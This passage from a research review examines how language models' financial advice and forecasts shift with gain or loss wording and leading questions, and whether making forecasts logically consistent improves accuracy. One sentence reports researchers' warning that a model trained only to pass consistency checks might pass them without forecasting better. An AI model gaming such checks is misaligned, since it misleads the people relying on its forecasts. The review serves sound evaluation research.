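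People show both patterns, which psychologists treat as separate effects. Attribute framing describes one feature of an option favourably or unfavourably. For example, people gave a research team a smaller budget when they read about its failures than when they read about its successes. Risky-choice framing presents a sure option and a gamble either both as gains or both as losses, as in the disease problem.

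### Advice about a single risky step

Zhang and colleagues tested models on 240 decision scenarios, 60 of them about finance, using the kind of question a client might ask. In one scenario, a user is thinking of putting $8,000 of their $20,000 savings into a friend's startup. The gain prompt gives a 60% chance of a positive financial outcome, and the loss prompt gives a 40% chance of not getting one. In both, the user asks what to do. The researchers repeated each scenario with success chances of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain, and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

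The recommendation changed in 2,153 of 6,644 matched pairs (32.4%). Only 42 pairs (0.63% of all pairs) switched between yes and no. The other 2,111 changes (98.1% of all changes) were to or from "uncertain".

| After gain wording | After loss wording | Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | No | 1,301 |
| Yes | Uncertain | 681 |
| No, or uncertain | One step more favourable | 129 |
| Yes or no | The opposite | 42 |
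| Any | The same | 4,491 |

At least 92% of the changes therefore made the advice less favourable after loss wording. If the wording had only added random variation, about half of the changes would have made it more favourable.

A change from "uncertain" to "no" is smaller than a reversal, but it could still decide whether the user invests. The prompt doesn't give the size of the possible profit, so it is hard to say which answer is better, and "uncertain" is defensible under either wording. If the user would lose the whole $8,000 on failure, the investment would need a potential profit of $32,000 to break even on average at a 20% chance of success, but only $2,000 at an 80% chance.

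Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings by an average of 0.285 points. The increase was largest, at 0.535 points, when the chance of success was 20%. In that case the gain prompt contained 20% and the loss prompt contained 80%, so the models may have reacted partly to the larger number. That can't be the whole explanation, because at an 80% chance of success the loss prompt contained the smaller number and the risk rating still rose by 0.109 points.

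Three annotators also noticed the difference when they read 140 pairs of responses without knowing which model or wording had produced them. On average, they judged that the responses to loss wording presented the action as riskier (3.51 against 3.24 out of 5) and guided the user more firmly (3.55 against 3.23).

| Model | Recommendation changed | Flipped between yes and no | Rise in risk rating |
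|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.33% | 1.98% | 0.729 |
| GPT-5 | 33.40% | 1.47% | 0.282 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.56% | 0.21% | 0.143 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.17% | 0.21% | 0.448 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.38% | 0.43% | 0.069 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.81% | 0.00% | 0.195 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.58% | 0.11% | 0.115 |

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the overall figure; the other six models average about 27%. Qwen3-VL-235B, which wrote out its reasoning before answering, had the lowest rate but still changed its recommendation in more than a fifth of pairs. Zhang and colleagues report the four domains together, so the rate for the financial scenarios alone could be higher or lower than 32.4%.

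To measure how often replies disagree when a prompt is repeated, the researchers rewrote 32 of the scenarios in a conversational style and sent every prompt three times to each of three models. Replies disagreed 7.12% of the time when the wording was the same and 34.32% of the time when it changed, a gap of about 27 percentage points.

The 7.12% repeat disagreement is an average over the three models, so no single model's rate could have been higher than about 21%. GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation between wordings in 56.5% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0%, both well above that maximum. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was 14.1%, below that maximum, so this control can't show whether the wording affected it.

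### A certain loss or a gamble

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (Chandramouli and Gernand, 2026) tested models on choosing between two options instead of advising on one. The four scenarios resemble the disease problem, and one is about money, with an organisation's $600,000 reserve fund at risk. The safe option preserves $200,000 for certain. The gamble has an unknown chance, plausibly between 10% and 50%, of preserving the whole fund, and otherwise preserves nothing. In the loss version, the safe option loses $400,000 for certain, and the gamble loses either nothing or everything.

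The other scenarios involve a disease outbreak, a storm and a wildfire. The researchers sent each prompt 30 times at temperature 1 and collected 11,519 choices. In some runs, the model answered straight away. In others, it could first choose up to two, three or four of seven information cards, on subjects such as cost, timing and the worst case.

The table shows how many percentage points less often each model chose the safe option after loss wording. The last column covers the reserve fund alone, with the runs at two, three and four cards combined.

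| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards | Reserve fund, with cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 | 12 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 | −1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 | 2 |

Without cards, loss wording shifted all six models strongly towards the gamble. They chose the safe option in 83% to 100% of runs with gain wording, but in 5% to 70% with loss wording.

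The size of these gaps depends on how the scenario is phrased. Chandramouli and Gernand also tried two paraphrases of each scenario, keeping the same numbers and gain or loss wording. Without cards, the gap varied between the three versions by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

An older pair of questions about money moved answers in the same direction. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave models Tversky and Kahneman's money problem with larger sums. After receiving $1,000, a model chose between a sure gain of $500 and an even chance of gaining $1,000 or nothing. After receiving $2,000, it chose between a sure loss of $500 and an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing. Both questions offer the same final sums. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the sure option in the first question and the gamble in the second in all 100 runs. Llama 3 70B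 chose the sure option both times in all 100 runs.

Three models reversed their answers every time, even though Bini and colleagues put both questions in one prompt, which usually makes answers more consistent. But the prompt told the models to treat the two scenarios as completely separate, which may have made them less likely to compare the totals. This version also dates from 1979, so the models may have learned the typical human answer in training.

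A correction that suits one type of question could make the other worse. If a client asks whether to buy a share and the prompt mentions its chance of falling, Zhang and colleagues' results suggest the model will be more cautious than if the prompt mentioned its chance of rising. If the client already owns a share that has fallen and asks whether to sell at a certain loss or hold for a chance to recover, the results on gambles suggest loss wording will make the model more likely to advise holding. Making the model recommend more risk whenever a prompt mentions losses might help the buyer but would push the owner further towards holding.

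### What reading more changed

Every model's gap was smaller with two cards than with none. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided before most of the runs that a gap within 10 points either way, including its margin of error, would matter little in practice. Of the 18 results with cards, only Qwen3 235B with two cards and GPT-4.1 with four met this standard.

Most models did better on the reserve fund scenario. With cards, GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose to secure the $200,000 almost every time under both wordings. Llama 4 Maverick did so in 78 of 90 runs after loss wording. GPT-4o-mini always chose the safe option after gain wording, but in only 19 of 90 runs after loss wording. For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, most of the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario, which described deaths. A test that used only that famous problem would therefore exaggerate how much wording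 affects these two models' financial choices.

Most of the cards counted against the gamble, so this result doesn't show that information removes the effect. On the reserve fund, they listed a possible breach of loan terms and a likely loss of the full $600,000. Even without the cards, the gamble was slightly worse on average than the safe option if its chance of success was 30%, the middle of the range, because it would preserve an average of $180,000. Models nearly always chose the safe option after gain wording, so any added reason to choose it could change their choices only after loss wording, which would narrow the gap. Cards that favoured the gamble might have had a different effect.

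The cards also restated the outcomes. The benefits card described what each option would keep, and the worst-case card described what it would lose. A model that opened both saw gain and loss wording, whichever the original prompt used. The gap could have shrunk for this reason, or because adding cards changed the prompt's format.

Comparing two cards with four avoids the change of format. The gap fell by 7 to 13 points in four models but grew by 8 points in Qwen3 235B and by 30 points in GPT-4o-mini, so giving a model more to read does not reliably remove the effect.

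Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original four scenarios to 198 students at Penn State, who could open up to four cards. When students opened no cards or one, they chose the safe option 69% of the time with gain wording and 49% with loss wording. The wording made no clear difference when they opened more.

That looks like the models' pattern, but the cause is unclear because each topic appeared in only one wording and the gain scenarios always came first. The 19-point gap (before rounding) could reflect the topic or the order. The students also chose how much to read, and they opened at most one card in 28% of decisions with gain wording and 54% of those with loss wording, perhaps because they were getting tired. The comparison therefore can't show that reading more made the students less sensitive to wording.

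Chandramouli and Gernand tested only models that answer without reasoning first. They cite a 2026 comparison of 20 models by Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, which found that wording affected the risky choices of conversational models but not of reasoning models. This may seem to conflict with the other experiment, in which Qwen3-VL-235B changed its recommendations, but the benefit of reasoning may depend on whether the prompt contains everything needed to compare the options. A model can calculate that keeping $200,000 of $600,000 is the same as losing $400,000, but it would need to know the possible profit to calculate whether the friend's startup is worth $8,000.

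### Preferences and beliefs in larger models

The money pair was one of sixteen psychology questions that Bini and colleagues put to twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. Six questions concerned preferences, such as choices between gambles. The other ten concerned beliefs and included tests for the gambler's fallacy, the mistake of expecting tails after a run of heads. The researchers asked each question 100 times and classified each answer as rational, as the typical human mistake, or as neither.

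| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, of 6 | Belief questions with mostly rational answers, of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3 | 8 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 | 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 | 5 |

All four models avoided the gambler's fallacy in every run. In every run of another question, they also preferred known odds to unknown ones, a common human preference that violates expected utility theory.

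As models developed, their answers became more human-like on preference questions and more rational on belief questions. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question, the small Claude 3 Haiku to three and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. On beliefs, Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two questions, Gemini 1.5 Flash to five and Gemini 1.5 Pro to all ten. Across the four families, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than their predecessors to give human-like answers about preferences, and 41 points more likely to give rational answers about beliefs.

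The results for model size are less clear. Larger models were 33 points less likely than smaller ones to give a rational answer about preferences, but the rise in human-like answers was not statistically significant. The comparison also treats GPT-4o as a smaller version of GPT-4, although OpenAI has not published the size of either model. There were only six preference questions, so one or two of them could explain much of the pattern.

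Two tasks closer to investing gave similar results. In one, models saw a chart of past values in a random series and forecast the next ones. The larger models judged fairly accurately how long a high or low value would last, while the smaller ones expected it to last too long. But the larger models made the same mistake when they forecast five steps ahead. In the other task, models saw a share's price chart and decided how much to invest. The larger models' decisions depended more on the visually striking parts of the chart, as people's decisions do.

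Bini and colleagues' classification of preferences is stricter than a consistency check. On the money pair, they counted an answer as rational only if the model chose the sure option both times. They classified a model that gambled both times as "neither", even though it treated the two descriptions alike and an investor comfortable with risk could reasonably make the same choices. This strictness doesn't account for the three large models' results, because their choices changed between the two descriptions in every run.

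Bini and colleagues conjecture, but did not test, that training on human ratings teaches models human preferences, while more data and computing power help them find correct statistical answers. A good record on probability questions is not enough reason to trust a model's advice about risk. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered all ten belief questions rationally but reversed its choice on the money pair every time.

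### When the question suggests an answer

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) defines "framing effect" as the influence of a question that suggests its own answer. Its benchmark has 756 texts and tasks from law, medicine, finance and robotics, including 200 posts from an online personal finance forum. The finance task is to sort posts into categories such as debt, fraud or housing, not to give advice.

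In one post, someone asks whether a couple should file for bankruptcy jointly when only one spouse has debt. A question about the post can suggest the right category ("Is this an issue of debt and repayment?") or a wrong one, such as credit reporting. In the multiple-choice version, the model reads the suggestion and then picks one of four categories.

Nine open models chose the right category 55% to 62% of the time when the question didn't suggest an answer. Accuracy rose to between 70% and 90% when the question suggested the right answer, and was between 48% and 62% when it suggested a wrong one. These figures combine finance with law and medicine, so they don't show how accurate the models were on the finance posts alone.

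Larger models followed the suggestions less. When the question named a category without giving a reason, Llama 3.1 8B was right 84.4% of the time if the category was correct and 34.3% if it was wrong. For the 70B version, the figures were 67.3% and 61.0%. This fits Bini and colleagues' finding that larger models do better on questions with a correct answer.

Kim and colleagues also report strict accuracy, where a model gets credit for a text only if it answers every version of the question correctly. All nine models scored 0% on yes-or-no questions and between 1.4% and 35.2% on multiple-choice questions.

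The zeros make the models look worse than they are, because each finance post has about 64 yes-or-no questions. A model that answered each one correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 64 right for only about 4% of posts. The models' average accuracy on these questions is more informative, but it was also poor, ranging from 52% to 61%. Always answering "yes" would score 50%, because every question also appears in a negated form with the opposite answer.

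Many of the versions are also not equivalent. Some add a misleading premise that points to the wrong category. In a legal example, someone asks how to sue a company whose local store has closed. One version asks whether this is a question about courts, "based on the user's dissatisfaction" with the closed store. The post is about courts, but the official answer is "no", apparently because the stated reason is wrong. A model that answers "yes" may therefore have classified the post correctly.

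Even without a premise, a suggestion can carry information. "This is a debt question, right?" has the same true answer as "Is this a debt question?", but it also shows the model what the user believes. A sensible reader might give that belief some weight when the categories overlap, as debt and credit reporting do for a bankrupt couple. But it should not outweigh clear evidence in the post, and a 50-point gap in Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy is hard to justify.

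### Rewriting the prompt

Zhang and colleagues tested a fix on the 32 conversational scenarios. They replaced the probability in each prompt with a sentence that gave the chances of both success and failure. The share of pairs in which the recommendation changed fell from 34.20% to 6.68%, and the difference in risk ratings almost disappeared.

The repair makes the two prompts the same. A gain prompt with a 60% chance of success and a loss prompt with a 40% chance of failure receive the same sentence. The remaining 6.68% is therefore just repeat disagreement, which is why it is so close to the 7.12% the researchers had measured by sending the same prompt again. The repair would produce equal advice from any model with the same repeat disagreement, however strongly wording affected the model.

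Rewriting questions in this way could still be useful. If a bank's software did it, two clients with the same facts would get the same advice, apart from random variation. But the software would have to find the relevant probability in each message and work out what its complement means. Also, the standard sentence always puts success first, and a model might give different advice if failure came first.

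The rewritten prompts could also serve as a baseline for identifying which wording shifted the advice, but Zhang and colleagues report only how consistent the advice became. Their "neutral" prompt doesn't help either, because it also gives only the chance of a positive outcome.

Zhang and colleagues kept both wordings but told the models to identify both probabilities and base their advice on them, regardless of how the prompt phrased the outcome. The recommendation still changed in 22.83% of pairs, about a third fewer than without the instruction.

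General appeals to rationality had even less effect in Bini and colleagues' experiments. Telling models to think like a rational investor who uses expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Telling them to think like an ordinary retail investor lowered that share by 3.9 points on preference questions.

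Longer instructions didn't help. On three questions about gambles, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility made no statistically significant difference. Adding a summary of prospect theory, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes, reduced the share of rational answers by about 29 percentage points compared with the short instruction. Bini and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, but the summary may instead have prompted the models to answer as people usually do.

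### Which pairs were fair

The three tests of gain and loss wording meet the conditions for a fair pair of prompts to different degrees.

| Feature of a fair pair | Startup question | Reserve fund, no cards | Money pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| States both outcomes | No | For the gamble only | Yes |
| Gives exact quantities | Probability only | Amounts only | Yes |
| Explains how the wording was chosen | No | No | No |
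| Shows both versions together | No | No | Yes, but as separate scenarios |

Bini and colleagues' pair of money questions comes closest to a fair test. It states every amount and probability, so the model doesn't have to assume any, and it leaves little for the model to infer about the person asking. The three models that reversed their choices violated description invariance. This is good evidence of a framing effect in those models, but it comes from a single famous problem, and the models are now at least two years old.

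Chandramouli and Gernand's reserve fund problem is nearly as good. A model that reads the sums as exact can find the unstated part of the safe option by subtracting the stated amount from $600,000. The uncertain chance of success is the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Zhang and colleagues have the most realistic questions and the best control for chance, but a model can legitimately infer more from the wording of their pairs. The user writes in the first person, so a model could take loss wording as a sign of worry and reasonably give more cautious advice. A bias against loss wording would also make the advice more cautious, so even a strong shift in that direction doesn't distinguish bias from legitimate inference unless the prompt states that the wording was chosen at random.

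None of the four studies tested a model released since mid-2026. Chandramouli and Gernand used Claude Opus 5.5 to write their paraphrases but did not test it. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the published rates may not apply to the models investors use now.

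## Whether more consistent forecasts are more accurate

Models that contradict themselves less generally make more accurate forecasts. Researchers can test this because they can compare a profit forecast with the company's reported results, whereas they can't prove a recommendation about a friend's startup right or wrong. But adjusting a model's forecasts to make them consistent sometimes improves accuracy and sometimes reduces it.

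Fluri and colleagues began this work with 380 questions about events still in the future, most of them in 2025 or later, so they couldn't tell whether more consistent forecasts were more accurate. Besides complements and paraphrases, they asked about quantities that can move in only one direction, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They also tested whether forecasts followed Bayes' rule, which requires P(A | B) × P(B) to equal P(B | A) × P(A). GPT-4's forecasts had large violations on 11% to 16% of the first three kinds of question and on 59% of the Bayes' rule questions. The Bayes' rule figure is high partly because the scoring took the square root of the gap between the two products, so a gap of 0.04 counted as large. Repeating the same question produced less than a fifth as many large violations as paraphrasing it. When GPT-4 answered each question together with its opposite, it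 became more consistent on complement pairs, but its large violations on paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

### Building groups of related questions

Paleka and colleagues solved this problem by using questions that were settled after the models' training data ended but before the models were tested. Their method has five steps.

1. Collect questions with known results. They took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, and had a language model write others from news articles, of which they used 1,000.
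2. Have GPT-4o write related questions. One question is enough for a paraphrase or a negation. Two questions can produce a third, such as whether both events will happen.
3. Discard bad groups. GPT-4o rates how sensible each combination is, which removes questions such as whether a rocket company will reach a certain value if Sri Lanka grows more rice. A further check rejects groups that lack the intended logical relation.
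4. Ask the forecaster each question separately.
5. Score each group for consistency, and score the original questions against what happened.

The study used ten checks and 15 forecasters, built from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models with and without step-by-step reasoning. Most forecasters answered 5,000 groups of questions.

### Two scores for a violation

The first score is the guaranteed profit a trader could make by correcting the forecasts. In the sure-loss argument, the agent's prices never change, so a trader could repeat the same bets and earn any amount. Paleka and colleagues make the profit finite by imagining a market maker that uses the logarithmic scoring rule and whose price moves as the trader buys or sells. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns ln(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't.

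Let a be the model's probability that the retailer's profit will exceed $100 million, and b its probability that the profit will not. The trader moves the two prices to p and 1 − p, which sum to 1. If the profit exceeds $100 million, the trader earns

ln(p/a) + ln(p/(1 − b)) = ln(p² / (a(1 − b))).

If it does not, the trader earns

ln((1 − p)² / ((1 − a)b)).

A higher p raises the first amount and lowers the second, so the guaranteed profit is largest where the two are equal:

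p / (1 − p) = √(a(1 − b) / ((1 − a)b)).

With a = 0.65 and b = 0.50, the right-hand side is √(0.325/0.175), or about 1.363. The corrected probability is 1.363/2.363, or about 0.577, and the corrected probability of the opposite outcome is about 0.423. Whatever the retailer reports, the trader earns ln(0.5768²/0.325), or about 0.023. Paleka and colleagues count a group as inconsistent if the profit is at least 0.01, so the retailer pair counts as inconsistent.

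This score penalises a mismatch more when the probabilities are close to 0 or 1. For example, 0.50 and 0.60 add up to 0.10 more than 1, and 0.89 and 0.01 add up to 0.10 less than 1, but the trader earns 0.010 from the first pair and 0.057 from the second. In the second pair, the same outcome has an 11% chance according to one answer and a 1% chance according to the other, which is a serious disagreement for anyone insuring against it.

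The second score, which Paleka and colleagues call frequentist, allows for chance. It imagines a forecaster that simulates the world 400 times for each question and reports how often the event happened. The answers of such a forecaster would conflict slightly even if its simulation were perfect. For a complement pair, the score is

|a + b − 1| / √(a(1 − a) + b(1 − b) + 0.001),

where the 0.001 prevents division by zero. The retailer pair scores 0.217. The cut-off is 0.129, which the imaginary forecaster would exceed only about 1% of the time, so the pair fails this test too. The number 400 sets how strict the test is and does not describe any real model, so a researcher still needs to measure repeat disagreement separately.

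### Which checks track accuracy

Paleka and colleagues then compared each forecaster's violations with its Brier score. Lower is better for both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate. The table shows six of the ten checks.

| Check | Forecasting sites, arbitrage | Forecasting sites, frequentist | News questions, arbitrage | News questions, frequentist |
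|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional: P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| "A and B" no more likely than A or than B | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Complement | 0.60 | 0.67 | −0.36 | −0.13 |
| Same probability for two paraphrases | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Nested events | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| "A or B" at least as likely as A or as B | 0.14 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.31 |
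| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

The conditional check was the best guide to accuracy. Under this check, a model that gives a 60% chance that interest rates will fall, and an 80% chance that the retailer will beat $100 million if they do, must give a 48% chance that both will happen. The forecaster that always answers 0.50 passes the complement and paraphrase checks but fails this one, because it should answer 0.25 for both events happening. The conditional check is hard to pass by accident, which may be why it is a better guide to accuracy than the others.

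The complement check, the simplest test of logic, predicted accuracy fairly well on questions from the forecasting sites but not on news questions. The negative correlations do not show that inconsistency helps, because the sample was small. After Paleka and colleagues excluded forecasters that did worse than always answering 0.50, at most 14 remained, and with 14 a correlation has to exceed about 0.53 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level.

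Good models may simply be better at everything, and Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation between consistency and accuracy. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions. The combined consistency scores correlated more strongly, but there were too few forecasters to establish the difference. Even so, this is better evidence than the correlation of 0.314 reported for earnings calls, because no forecaster can pass all ten consistency checks by giving the same answer to every question.

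### Forecasts of share returns

In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ran a similar comparison on shares. They gave 15 models the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed share and asked about the next day's return. They divided possible returns into four ranges, by whether the return was positive or negative and whether it was larger than usual for that share. The four ranges can be combined into 14 events, such as "a small rise or a small fall", and the models gave a probability for each in a separate conversation. The researchers repeated this for 100 combinations of share and date.

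They calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that a trader could guarantee from any set of bets on the 14 events, rather than checking one rule at a time. For the retailer pair, this would be 7.5 cents, because the trader would stake 50 cents on each ticket. The figure is also the smallest possible error in the model's least accurate answer, so at least one of the answers in the retailer pair must be off by 0.075 or more.

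The guaranteed profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by coherence gave nearly the same order as ranking them by Brier score, with a rank correlation of 0.91. But coherence varied a hundredfold, while Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and only 32 in accuracy.

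Little may have been predictable in this test beyond how often returns of each size occur. Suppose returns fall into the four ranges 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of the time, as a bell curve implies. A forecaster who gave those frequencies for every share on every day would be perfectly coherent and would have an average Brier score of about 0.205, near the middle of the models' range. Random departures from these frequencies would make a model both less coherent and less accurate, which would explain why the coherence and accuracy rankings agree. In that case, the correlation doesn't show that coherent models have more information about particular companies. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test period, which may have included the outcomes.

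More information made the forecasts less coherent. For GPT-OSS-120B, naming the company raised the guaranteed profit slightly, and adding a news headline about the company raised it a lot. This doesn't prove that the forecasts became less accurate, since a headline can be informative even if a model uses it unevenly across the 14 questions.

### Correcting one model's forecasts

Paleka and colleagues tested what happens when a single model is made more consistent, which a correlation across models can't show. They used GPT-4o mini with a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, the program writes a related one, gets the model's forecasts for both, and returns the corrected probability that the trader would set. For the retailer, it would return 0.577 instead of 0.65.

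They tried three kinds of related question. The third, called expected evidence, brings in another event, such as a fall in interest rates. The chance that the retailer beats $100 million must equal the average of its chance if rates fall and its chance if they do not, weighted by how likely each case is. The table shows average arbitrage scores and Brier scores on the news questions.

| Correction | Violations of the check being corrected | Violations across all ten checks | Brier score |
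|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.030 | 0.185 |
| Complement | 0.036 → 0.012 | 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Paraphrase | 0.013 → 0.006 | 0.028 | 0.176 |
| Expected evidence | 0.015 → 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.172 |

Each correction reduced violations of its own check. The complement correction also made the forecasts about 10% less accurate and increased violations overall. Applying it four times almost eliminated the mismatch between complements but more than doubled violations of the conditional check. The Brier score was still 0.201. The other two corrections improved accuracy by 5% and 7%. Paleka and colleagues describe these runs as preliminary and conclude that the corrections did not reliably improve accuracy. They warn that training a model only to pass consistency checks might produce one that passes them without forecasting any better.

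### How a correction can hurt

These results do not contradict the accuracy dominance theorem. The theorem guarantees that some correction improves the combined score for all the answers in a group, whatever happens, while these Brier scores cover only the question that someone originally asked.

Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.65 that the retailer's profit will exceed $100 million. Then the model's first answer was right and its second was wrong. The accuracy dominance correction replaces these answers with 0.575 and 0.425. On average, an error of size d in a probability adds d² to the Brier score.

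| Question | Evidence supports | Original answer | Corrected answer | Added to the Brier score, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above $100 million? | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.575 | 0 → 0.0056 |
| Not above $100 million? | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.425 | 0.0225 → 0.0056 |

The average squared error over both questions falls from 0.0113 to 0.0056, as the theorem implies. But for an investor who asked only the first question, the correction made a perfect forecast worse. If the evidence had supported 0.50 instead, the same correction would have halved that investor's error of 0.15.

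The complement correction would reduce accuracy if GPT-4o mini answered negated questions less accurately than the originals, because it would mix better forecasts with worse ones. Paraphrases are probably about as easy to answer as the originals, so averaging across them mostly cancels random errors.

*Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point with an election. A forecaster gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. The second chance can't be higher than the first, and the smallest correction sets both to 45%. If the true chances are 50% and 40%, the correction improves both forecasts. If they are 40% and 30%, the first forecast was already right and the correction makes it less accurate. Both cases are plausible, so the forecasts alone don't reveal which one applies,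 but Yuan and colleagues argue that the reasons behind each forecast might reveal it.

### Reconciling forecasts by their reasons

Yuan and colleagues, two of whom work at Bridgewater AIA Labs, used ForecastBench for their test. It is a public collection of yes-or-no questions, some from prediction markets such as Polymarket and others from regularly updated datasets, including Yahoo! Finance and an American database of economic statistics. The team built its system in three stages.

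1. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones: its complement, a set of nested events and, where possible, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen. With the original, this made about seven questions on average. Another model screened the groups, and a manual check of 150 approved groups found no mistakes.
2. GPT-5.1 searched the web and forecast each question separately, with a short explanation and lists of reasons for and against. The search excluded prediction markets and anything published after the question's release date.
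3. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, read all the questions in a group with their forecasts and reasons, and produced a new probability for each.

The researchers trained the smaller model on earlier questions with three goals of roughly equal weight: a low Brier score on the original questions, few violations of the logical relations, and small changes to GPT-5.1's forecasts. They tested it on 1,587 questions released between May and July 2026, after its training data ended. The Brier score fell from 0.1517 to 0.1375, a 9.3% improvement, and the three measures of inconsistency fell by 82% to 90%. Accuracy improved by 11.1% on the market questions and 7.7% on the dataset questions.

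Comparisons with other methods suggest that consistency did not make the forecasts more accurate, though these figures alone might suggest that it did. In the table, negative numbers are improvements on GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

| Method | Brier score | Violations: complements and alternatives | Violations: nested events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | −9.32% | −86% | −83% |
| Trained without the consistency goal | −9.69% | −52% | −37% |
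| Trained on ten forecasts of the same question, with no related questions | −8.88% | −58% | −50% |
| Average of ten GPT-5.1 forecasts | −6.57% | −42% | −53% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, given the reasons | −5.83% | −18% | −2% |
| Smallest change that makes forecasts exactly consistent | −2.79% | −100% | −100% |
| Trained without the reasons | −2.67% | −82% | −79% |
| Untrained GPT-5.1, told to obey the logical relations but not given the reasons | +3.98% | −100% | −100% |

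The two methods that removed every violation were among the three worst for accuracy. Forcing exact consistency with the smallest possible changes improved the Brier score by only 2.79%. When the researchers gave GPT-5.1 its own forecasts and told it to reconcile them, the revised forecasts followed every rule but were 3.98% less accurate. That version left out the reasons behind the forecasts, so GPT-5.1 had to reconcile them without the evidence from its searches.

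The reasons made the biggest difference. Without them, the trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.32% to 2.67%, although it removed nearly as many violations. Accuracy was essentially unchanged when the consistency goal was dropped from training, or when the related questions were replaced with ten forecasts of the same question.

Yuan and colleagues write that all three ingredients are necessary to improve both accuracy and consistency. This is fair for improving both at once, but for accuracy alone, their results support only the need for the reasons. The small model seems to have forecast better because it learned from past outcomes how to weigh GPT-5.1's evidence, and it became more consistent because the researchers also rewarded it for consistency.

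Averaging ten forecasts needs no training, and its accuracy was not statistically distinguishable from that of the full method. The comparison may be even less certain than the published tests imply, because they appear to treat forecasts of the same quantity for several dates as independent.

Making GPT-5.1's forecasts consistent improved accuracy more on negated questions, such as whether a profit will fail to reach $100 million, than on the original questions, such as whether it will exceed that amount. Before reconciliation, the model's Brier score was 0.1517 on the original questions and 0.1765 on the negated ones, although the answer to one determines the answer to the other. This supports the idea that negated questions are harder, at least for this model. Reconciliation improved the score on the negated questions by 20%, to 0.1411, and almost closed the gap between the two versions.

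Training a model to forecast can also make it more consistent, even without a direct reward for consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, to train the small model Qwen3-8B to forecast. On Paleka and colleagues' ten checks, its arbitrage violations fell by 15% overall and its frequentist violations by 4%. Arbitrage violations on "A and B" questions fell by 75%, but complement pairs became less consistent. Yuan and colleagues' model also removed many violations when trained without the consistency goal. Training for better forecasts therefore seems to improve consistency somewhat, while forcing forecasts to be consistent improves accuracy much less.

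### From forecasts to investment advice

Some of these results apply directly to investing. ForecastBench includes questions about share prices and economic statistics, and forecasts of these must follow the same rules as election forecasts. But Yuan and colleagues group the financial questions with those from other datasets, so their 7.7% improvement may not hold for shares. Share returns are also unusually hard to predict, which leaves less room for any method to improve forecasts.

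A better Brier score does not guarantee better decisions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a test in which half the questions are coin flips and the other half concern rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who knows only these frequencies averages a Brier score of about 0.149. One who predicts every rare event perfectly, but still can't predict the coin flips, improves this only to 0.125. If the rare events were bankruptcies, the second forecaster would be far more valuable to a lender despite the small difference in scores.

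Correcting a forecast can change the advice based on it. Suppose an investor gains $80 if the retailer's profit exceeds $100 million and loses $120 otherwise. The investment breaks even if the probability that profit exceeds $100 million is 0.60.

| Forecast | Probability above $100 million | Expected result | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first question | 0.65 | +$10 | Invest |
| Implied by the second question | 0.50 | −$20 | Decline |
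| After correction | 0.575 | −$5 | Decline |

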